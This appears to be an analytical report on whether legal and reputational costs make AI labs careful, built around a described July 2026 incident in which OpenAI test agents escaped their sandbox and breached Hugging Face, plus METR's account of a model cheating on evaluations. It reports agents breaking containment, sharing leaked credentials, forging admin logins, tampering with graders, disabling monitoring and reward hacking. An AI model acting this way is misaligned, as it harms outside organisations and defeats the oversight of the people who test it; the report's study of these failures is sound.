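# Whether reputational and legal costs deter AI labs from losing control of their models

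## The question and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In 2026 several developers of advanced AI disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a cybersecurity test and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July.

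A company whose product hacks a stranger can expect angry customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators. That prospect might make the company careful without anyone forcing it to be. Lawyers and economists call this deterrence, which means that those who could prevent a harm do so because they expect to bear the consequences. People disagree about how well it works on AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some think a breach hurts a lab so much that the lab needs no further reason to prevent it. Others think labs profit from such stories, because a dangerous model is also an impressive one.

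In this report, an agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Labs test agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep what runs inside them away from other systems and the internet. A lab's evaluation infrastructure is its sandboxes plus the other computers, networks, tasks and scoring programs it uses for testing. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. The model need not have long-term plans of its own, and the loss of control need not be permanent.

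### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string as proof of success. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents first reached the internet in this episode on 8 July. They did so through a weakness in an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, and they used the same service to leave messages for one another. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked onto the public internet and posted them where other agents could pick them up. The break-in to Hugging Face's live systems began the next day and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

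The best source for the scale of the breach is an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, who exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

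Other reported figures mostly count different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but most never found the message board. The figure of 17,000 is the number of events in the attacker's log that Hugging Face analysed. The incident lasted about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, or five days or more counting from when the agents reached the internet.

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI knew about it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, said it did not know which model was behind it, and said it had contacted law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators found Hugging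 Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

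According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The two accounts are compatible because the figure of five datasets covers only customer content, not Hugging Face's own code and credentials.

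OpenAI first said that its models had taken material from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later established that the agents had failed to reach its main database but had got into a separate internal one, according to *Hugging Face Breach*, an article by the security vendor SOC Prime. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The agents had enough access to do much more damage than they did. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

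Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored and only secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's July statement had said they were looking for the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, however, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They then spent much of their effort working out how to fool this check. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues to how the scorer worked.

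The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this for no improvement in their score, but it still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts still differ in part. METR's account draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and seems more precise, but METR states plainly that it has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the text, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. Both accounts describe agents cheating on a test, and neither suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face, though the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

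### Why the safeguards were off

An evaluation is a test that a lab runs to find out what a model can do, or tends to do, often before deciding who may use the model and under what restrictions. The version that customers get is poorly suited to testing dangerous abilities because it comes with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A hacking test with classifiers running would largely measure how well they block requests, and the lab would learn little from a low score about what someone could do with the model after getting round them. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym without its classifiers, to measure the most its models could do and design safeguards accordingly.

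This is a reasonable practice, but it relies on the sandbox to contain the models. OpenAI's follow-up experiments, which it calls preliminary, indicate roughly how much protection it had given up. With the software and standing instructions of its commercial coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its level in the bare test set-up. A second model that reviews risky actions in that product would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

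A lab that wants to measure hacking skill has to switch off the filter that refuses hacking tasks. It is much less clear that the lab must also remove a reviewer that watches for attacks on systems outside the test, since blocking those attacks would not lower any score an agent had earned honestly. In its July statement, OpenAI moved some way toward this view, calling for stronger protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests.

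The choice of tasks made things worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators think that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI gave these tasks to a model it had trained to be highly persistent, and allowed some agents to work for days. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from the unsolved set.

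### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that a lab has every reason to avoid an incident like this, they may mean any of the following:

- A lab would not stage such an incident.
- A lab would rather not have one.
- A lab takes enough care to prevent one.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that OpenAI did not stage the breach. If OpenAI had arranged the attack, it would have had little reason to ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe, or to request the cancellation of credentials that no longer worked. Staying silent for five days while Hugging Face went to law enforcement would also have been a strange risk. The instructions that Wijk and colleagues examined told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the transcripts show the agents developing the plan to attack Hugging Face in their own exchanges. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive,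 said that he and his colleagues "strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Although much of the timeline comes from OpenAI and nobody asked the METR team to look for staging, all the evidence suggests that the breach was not staged.

It is also easy to accept that OpenAI would rather have avoided the breach. From 13 to 19 July its agents were breaking into its own research systems, and it had to rebuild a computing cluster afterwards. It shut down the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Even a lab that disliked an incident may make use of it in what it says afterwards, but that possibility gives no reason to think the lab welcomed the incident.

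The claim about care is the one that fails, and OpenAI's technical report shows how in its account of the weeks before the breach. By 26 May agents in training had reached the internet through the package service, and around that time an internal team noticed the forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported the main one to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and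 by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

A breach does not prove carelessness, since a careful lab can be unlucky. The weakness the agents used in July was previously unknown and separate from the one OpenAI had just closed. Warnings also look clearer in retrospect, and OpenAI concedes only that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

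OpenAI's defence is incomplete even if one does not accept California's allegation. An unknown weakness explains how the agents got out, but not why eleven days passed between their reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face had spotted and expelled them within days of the break-in. The weakness also does not explain OpenAI's decision to restart. By 5 July the company knew that it had lost control of a service on which the isolation of its agents depended. Staff had also seen agents using that service as a message board, once in May and again in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

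None of this requires bad faith. A driver who dreads a crash can still glance at a phone, because a two-second glance doesn't seem like a decision about crashing. However much OpenAI's leadership feared a scandal, that fear could have prevented this one only by changing what the on-call staff advised on 27 June or what the company demanded before it resumed testing on 7 July. On both dates, a halt was certain to delay the research, while the break-in at Hugging Face was still only a possibility, and it is not clear that anyone making those decisions had it in mind.

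## Why losing control of its test systems hurts a lab

A halt on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI's research, but letting the agents run on delayed it too, and probably by more. Losses of this kind support an argument that a lab has a selfish reason to keep control of the models it tests, even if no outsider ever complains:

1. A lab needs tests it can trust in order to know what a model can do, decide whether to release it and follow its own safety policy.
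2. Agents that cheat or escape spoil those tests.
3. Agents that escape can also damage the lab's own computers.
4. Repairs take staff and computing time away from developing models.
5. So a lab that cares only about itself has a reason to prevent such failures.

Commentators mostly made parts of this argument in passing, while answering the charge that OpenAI had staged the breach for publicity. Some of their answers depend on how outsiders would respond. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026) reproduces a post in which Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, ridicules the idea that a company would advertise a product that "commits multiple felonies". This gives a lab reason to fear the police, but not if the police never find out.

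Scott Alexander writes more directly about the lab's own losses in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company paused training after the breach. Alexander reasons that a pause could cut into OpenAI's product cycle and profits, so "they wouldn't invent an incident that would make them pause training!" He says he will retract this if it turns out that OpenAI had to rearrange its processors anyway and passed the pause off as a safety measure. Casey Newton makes the broadest claim, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*: "I doubt any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that can't be controlled". The best support for both writers came a month later, when OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

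Alexander and Newton wanted to show that OpenAI had not welcomed the breach. It is harder to tell whether the losses from such a breach would make a lab careful. That depends on how large the losses are and who inside the lab bears them.

### What a lab uses its tests for

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company is to halt further development of a model whose capabilities reach the level called Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, according to the passage that Platformer quotes, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. An inflated score on a hacking test could therefore stop a project unnecessarily, while a score that is too low could lead OpenAI to release a model with inadequate safeguards.

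A lab can evidently still learn something from a test that has gone wrong. Newton reports that AI safety experts took the Hugging Face breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. But the breach happened once, and hundreds of agents pooled their work, so it is weak evidence of what a single agent can do alone, which is what OpenAI had set up ExploitGym to measure.

### An 11-hour model or a 270-hour model

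The clearest example of cheating spoiling a measurement is an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026), an organisation outside OpenAI, published on 26 June, two weeks before the break-in. It involved no escape. METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which that rate reaches 50 per cent.

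Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark the task. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

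| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure makes sense because the model did not do the work, but it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have managed the task without cheating. It can also overstate that ability, because METR can only fail the cheating it detects. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software it never wrote. Leaving the attempts out avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end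 of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

If a lab wants to know whether Sol could handle a project that would take an engineer two weeks, or about 80 hours, the answer depends on which estimate of Sol's time horizon is right. Sol would probably fail if its horizon is 11.3 hours and probably succeed if it is 270 hours. The lab also could not say whether it was ahead of its competitors. Transformer notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest corresponds to nearly seven working weeks.

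Repeating the test might narrow the interval around each estimate, but the lab still would not know which estimate to use. To find out, it needs tasks that the model attempts without cheating. Testers may be able to help by changing the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, which METR thinks also affect how often a model cheats.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI could therefore still make some decisions, but the cheating removed much of the value of an outside check. METR had to rely partly on the lab's own numbers, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may well have cheated on other benchmarks too. The trend is also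 a useful guide only while new models stay close to it.

Cheating on ExploitGym could have misled OpenAI more directly. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct flag by cheating, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have credited the models with exploits they had never built. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander presumes that OpenAI threw out the results and asks whether a smarter model would have hidden the evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of these agents had already tried to erase or alter outputs and to inject malicious code into the grader's computing environment, though none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

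Cheating also does harm during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, so training taught the model to do it again. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. This harm may last longer than a spoiled test, which a lab can rerun, because a habit learned in training stays in the model until somebody trains it out.

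A lab might still tolerate losing control of its test systems. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which concerns models that learn to make their work look good, argues that sloppy work by AIs probably hurts safety more than capabilities. Capabilities research relies largely on trial and error, with results that are easy to check, while anticipating future risks depends on judgements that are hard to verify. If this is right, a lab could find its models a little unreliable for building better models and very unreliable for working out whether those models are safe. Only the first problem would slow its products.

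### What the agents did inside OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 that swarms of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained "administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems". No court has tested the allegation, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out. However, OpenAI's own account matches it on the central fact.

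According to OpenAI, agents stole the signing key of its internal package service on 13 July. A service uses its signing key to certify that a login is genuine, so anyone who has the key can forge logins. On 19 July, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take full control of a machine underneath the service, then moved into connected systems. The same day, in a separate test run, agents based on a different unreleased model found the key material and forging code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make themselves administrators again.

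This escalation gave the agents full control of a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI manages as one. They also obtained credentials for the cloud services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its access rights, and created public gateways that could have exposed part of the test system to the internet. The second run is troubling for any lab that tests several models on shared machines, because an unnoticed intrusion can leave behind tools that the next model tested could use.

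Bonta and OpenAI differ mainly over the word "critical". OpenAI says that the cluster supported virtual machines for research, and that the incident did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of its products. This dispute matters little to the argument from the lab's own losses, since OpenAI's researchers depended on these machines either way.

Most of this was access that the agents could have used to do damage, and the actual damage was smaller. The clearest example of damage was the package service outage on 4 July. In a near miss that began on 9 July, an agent worked on replacing a trusted software image, the packaged copy from which a test machine starts, with one of its own. It planted the substitute, and any test machine that loaded it would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it.

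Interference with monitoring may be more dangerous to a lab than either of these, because a lab that cannot see what its agents are doing cannot limit the rest of the damage. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Reuters had earlier quoted one unnamed person, in a passage that Platformer reproduces, as saying that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some tests of the models. Newton also suggests that a model that can escape its sandbox might eventually copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are about the most valuable thing a lab owns.

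### What the repairs took

The clean-up occupied far more people than the small team that had been running ExploitGym. OpenAI says the whole company responded, along with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and removed the package service from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it, which probably wasted much of the computing time spent on them. It also paused other training and moved staff to security work.

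OpenAI has not published a figure for any of these costs, and not everything it has spent since July can be attributed to the breach. It says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the incident and "separately" because of the capabilities of Astra, its next model, so some of the spending would have come anyway. The safeguards also have running costs. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work, whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. The monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, and a lab will weigh that expense against the incidents it expects to avoid.

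In this case, the benefit of monitoring seems to far outweigh the extra computing time it would have taken. OpenAI already had such monitors before July and used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The earlier monitors would probably have done worse, since OpenAI has improved them using what it learned from this incident. But even a less sensitive version might have saved OpenAI weeks of repairs, so it had a selfish reason to monitor these evaluations and still didn't.

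### Why the losses may not make a lab careful

One possible explanation is that a lab doesn't see every failure as a loss. Tests are meant to bring out bad behaviour, so a lab learns something when it finds some. METR called it "a reassuring sign" that Sol's cheating and concealment had been fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because worse tendencies would then probably be noticed too. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

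METR is right that a visible fault is better than a hidden one, but a lab can get that benefit by noticing the fault while the agent is still inside the sandbox. It does not need to let a model successfully attack outside systems to learn that the model will try. METR also credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of the models its own staff used, but this offers limited reassurance. On the day METR published its post, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service, and OpenAI did not discover the extent of the intrusion until 5 July, nine days later.

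A lab may also benefit from a wrong score. A high figure can help sell a model, and the same company can cite a lower one to argue that the model is not too dangerous to release. For Sol, those figures would be 270 hours and 11.3 hours. Even the breach advertised what the models could do, and Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that OpenAI turned the crisis to its advantage without having arranged it.

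Still, even a lab that misleads others has good reason to want accurate test results in private. It has to decide which work to give the model and how to guard it, and customers will eventually find out if a coding agent fakes its results. But the lab has much less reason to fix a test whose error is convenient, particularly if the fix would delay a release.

May and June 2026 come fairly close to a test of whether a lab's own losses are enough to deter it from losing control of its models. The agents were already getting onto the internet, but no outsider was complaining, so OpenAI had only its own interests to consider. It let the runs continue through the warnings of May and June, and suspended its cybersecurity tests, for about two days, only after the July outage, when the agents broke something its researchers were using.

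Bonta's explanation is that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it weakens the case that self-interest will solve the problem. Every major lab has a selfish reason to solve it and, on Pusateri's account, none has. The problem could simply be hard, but OpenAI's failure to run monitors it already had suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation.

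The rest may have to do with who bears the losses. When a test is spoiled, the people who designed it have to run it again, and when an agent gets into a server, the security team has to clean up. Whoever promised a release date may not hear about either. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and it has since drawn up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the July breach, teams did report regularly to the executives, and the largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. So a big enough incident can change the schedule, but only after the lab has suffered the harm it was supposed to prevent.

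Competition makes it harder for a lab to weigh the harm from an incident against the delay from precautions. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, argues that labs could control risk better by slowing down meaningfully, but does not expect them to. Alexander thinks that a lab which stopped on its own would lose its staff and funding to rivals. If time is that valuable, an incident that delays a lab by several weeks hurts it badly, but so does a precautionary halt of several days.

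The lab itself bears all of these losses, so it has a selfish reason to protect its test results, its computers and its staff's time. Its precautions protect other people only to the extent that they happen to cover them too. The damage to Hugging Face fell on outsiders, and a lab takes harm to outsiders into account only if law, reputation or conscience makes it. In July, OpenAI's alarms worked better for its own systems than for Hugging Face's. By OpenAI's account, the alert that began its investigation was triggered by the agents' attack on its internal infrastructure and came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

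## How much precaution the expected costs justify

Economists usually say that a company should take a precaution if it reduces the expected harm by more than it costs. A lab and the public will often disagree about which precautions pass this test, because part of the harm is external, meaning that other people bear it.

The standard model has seven quantities:

- c is the cost of the precaution, including the cost of any delay.
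- d is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of an incident.
- D is the lab's own loss if the incident happens.
- H is the external harm.
- q is the exposure probability, the chance that the incident becomes known to someone who can impose a cost for it.
- L is what exposure costs the lab in penalties and lost business.
- G is anything the lab gains from the publicity.

A lab that cares only about money takes the precaution if

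c < d × (D + q × (L − G))

while society is better off with the precaution if

c < d × (D + H).

The lab's formula omits H because the lab doesn't bear it. Society's formula omits L and G because they are mostly transfers of money. A fine passes from the lab to the state, and a customer who leaves one lab will often spend the same money at another.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab is about to run a large hacking test and could buy a monitoring system for $100 million. The system would cut the chance that agents break into another company from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, so d, the reduction in probability, is 0.15. A break-in would cost the lab $200 million in repairs and delay and would cost outsiders $1 billion. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone would trace a break-in to the lab, and exposure would cost the lab $300 million. The lab would gain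 nothing from the publicity.

The monitoring system is worth 0.15 × ($200 million + $1 billion) to society, which is $180 million, so society wants the lab to buy it. To the lab it is worth 0.15 × ($200 million + 0.5 × $300 million), or $52.5 million. The lab skips it. The table changes one figure at a time:

| Situation | Worth of the precaution to the lab | Does the lab pay $100 million for it? |
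|---|---|---|
| As described | $52.5 million | No |
| Exposure is certain (q = 1) | $75 million | No |
| Exposure costs the lab $2 billion (L = H ÷ q) | $180 million | Yes |
| The lab gains $100 million from publicity (G) | $45 million | No |

Making exposure certain would not be enough here, because the lab would still pay only $300 million for $1 billion of damage to others. If outsiders trace only half of all incidents to the lab responsible, each traced incident must cost the lab $2 billion for its average payment to match the harm. Lost business counts toward the $2 billion, so fines and damages need only cover the rest. The lab would buy this monitoring system once exposure cost it about $933 million, but at that figure it would still turn down other precautions that cost it more than $100 million and are worth even more to society.

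The lab in the example would still buy any equally effective precaution that cost less than $52.5 million, and its own losses alone would justify spending $30 million. The model therefore predicts that labs take cheap precautions and skip some expensive ones. That prediction fits badly with OpenAI's failure to switch on monitors it already had. A lab that overlooks a cheap precaution may not respond to a higher penalty as the formula predicts. The penalty might still help if the prospect of it led a senior manager to ask what the tests could cost.

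The formula also assumes that the lab knows d. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts overconfidence among the main reasons to expect too little care from AI companies, many of which are young and backed by venture capital. Suppose the lab in the example trusts its sandbox and puts the chance of a break-in at 4 per cent, or 1 per cent with monitoring, so it believes that d is 0.03. Even if it had to pay for all external harm, it would value the precaution at only $36 million and skip it, sincerely believing that it wasn't worth the cost. Liability gives a company a reason to care about a risk, but it can't correct a wrong estimate of that risk until something has gone wrong.

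### Harm larger than the company

The lab in the example can pay whatever a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what changes when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 loses the same $30,000 whether the court awards that sum or $100,000, so the last $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful. He may therefore take too little care, and may also take up an activity he should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

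The liability rule affects how much this weakens deterrence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between the two as a core dispute about harm done by AI agents.

Shavell showed that negligence gives a company short of money more reason to take care than strict liability does. Suppose care would cut the chance that the person with $30,000 causes a $100,000 accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent (the percentages are invented). That would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, care lowers his expected payment from $3,000 to $1,500, so he will spend at most $1,500 on it. Under negligence, a careful person owes nothing, so care lowers his expected payment to zero and he will spend up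 to $3,000. If care costs $2,000, he takes it under negligence but not under strict liability. If it costs $4,000, he skips it under both, although society would still gain.

The advantage of negligence is less clear for AI labs, because it depends on courts being able to define reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that even the leading labs don't know how to build safe systems. A lab that takes reasonable care would also pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence gives it no reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Weil prefers strict liability. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he argues that courts should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category to which strict liability already applies.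 If Shavell is right, strict liability makes it more important to deal with harms too large for a lab to pay for.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan and is now going to OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball imagines that someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt the company, since the damages would be more than six times what it is worth. He concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes of this size if doing so has real costs today. His example involves a human attacker, but the arithmetic is the same if AI agents do the damage on their own.

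Baker tries to make Ball's "little incentive" more precise. He gives the $5 trillion event a 1 in 10,000 chance, so preventing it is worth $500 million to society. He assumes the company would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, since much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in such a crisis. Prevention would then be worth only $40 million to the company, about a twelfth of its value to society.

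The company's spending falls by less than that, because the first precautions do the most good. Baker's figures imply that every $20 million spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by 90%. The company would then spend $13.3 million, although $35.2 million would be best for society. The difference in risk is much larger, with about a 1 in 46,000 chance of an attack at the company's level of spending and about 1 in 576,000 at the level best for society. Real safety spending may not reduce risk so smoothly, and nobody knows the true odds of a $5 trillion attack, so the example only illustrates how a moderate saving on precautions can leave a much larger danger.

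Baker's cap also looks too low for the owners. If a $400 billion judgment makes $800 billion of shares worthless, the shareholders lose $800 billion, even though the victims can collect only half of that. Preventing the event is then worth $80 million to the shareholders, which is still far below $500 million.

Trout tests whether labs are judgment-proof by considering a liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds it very implausible that this would ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thinks it could bankrupt many of the start-ups and is unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might either rescue it or abandon it. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but Ball's figure from the following year is $800 billion. A company worth that much could probably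 raise $20 billion, unless the incident that created the liability had also frightened its investors.

The judgment-proof problem matters for the larger disasters that a later escape might cause. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and that one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Damage on Katrina's scale would strain almost any lab, and damage on the pandemic's scale would exceed any lab's means. The damage to Hugging Face was far smaller, so limited assets cannot explain OpenAI's lack of care in July.

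### Which kind of ruin a lab fears

The basic judgment-proof argument assumes that an owner whose company goes bankrupt loses only what the company owns today. In a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout summarises, the owner also loses the profits the company would have earned later. This gives the company what they call a survival motive.

The risk of losing future profits can reverse Shavell's result. Suppose the person with $30,000 also runs a business whose future profits are worth $90,000 today. A $100,000 judgment would cost him both his savings and the business, $120,000 in all. Because he has more to lose than the victim does, he may spend more on preventing the accident than prevention is worth to everyone together.

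But a company can also fail because it earns too little, and every dollar it spends on care makes this more likely. In the model, a company can take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to its survival. When low profit is the main threat, it takes less care than is efficient, and even less than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict.

Studies of pollution suggest that firms do more harm when they are in financial trouble. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that had permits to release limited amounts of pollutants into public waterways and that eventually declared bankruptcy. They exceeded their limits 50 per cent more often as they approached bankruptcy, then returned to their earlier rate after filing. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that firms have more spills in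 years when their cash flow is low and in the years that follow. In two natural experiments, where events changed some firms' finances and not others', spills rose after firms lost money and fell after they gained it, which makes it more likely that money was the cause. Neither study proves that fear of ruin was the reason, since a firm without cash may be unable to afford repairs.

Several AI labs lose a great deal of money, but those that investors are willing to fund can still afford precautions. Trout cites a report that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 and that its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Yet investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025. A polluter on the edge of bankruptcy cuts maintenance because nobody will lend to it, whereas OpenAI was losing money because investors were willing to pay for its growth. Looking slow may still put such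 a lab's next round of funding at risk, since that funding depends on investors' belief that the lab will be among the winners.

I think this second fear is the stronger one at most of the start-ups. A rival's new model threatens them every few weeks, while a judgment large enough to destroy a lab requires a disaster that hasn't happened yet, a plaintiff who can prove the cause and a court that awards the money. The July breach is consistent with this, since OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking a compromised service offline. However, the breach was small compared with such a disaster, and even a lab that greatly feared a $100 billion lawsuit might not have connected the two.

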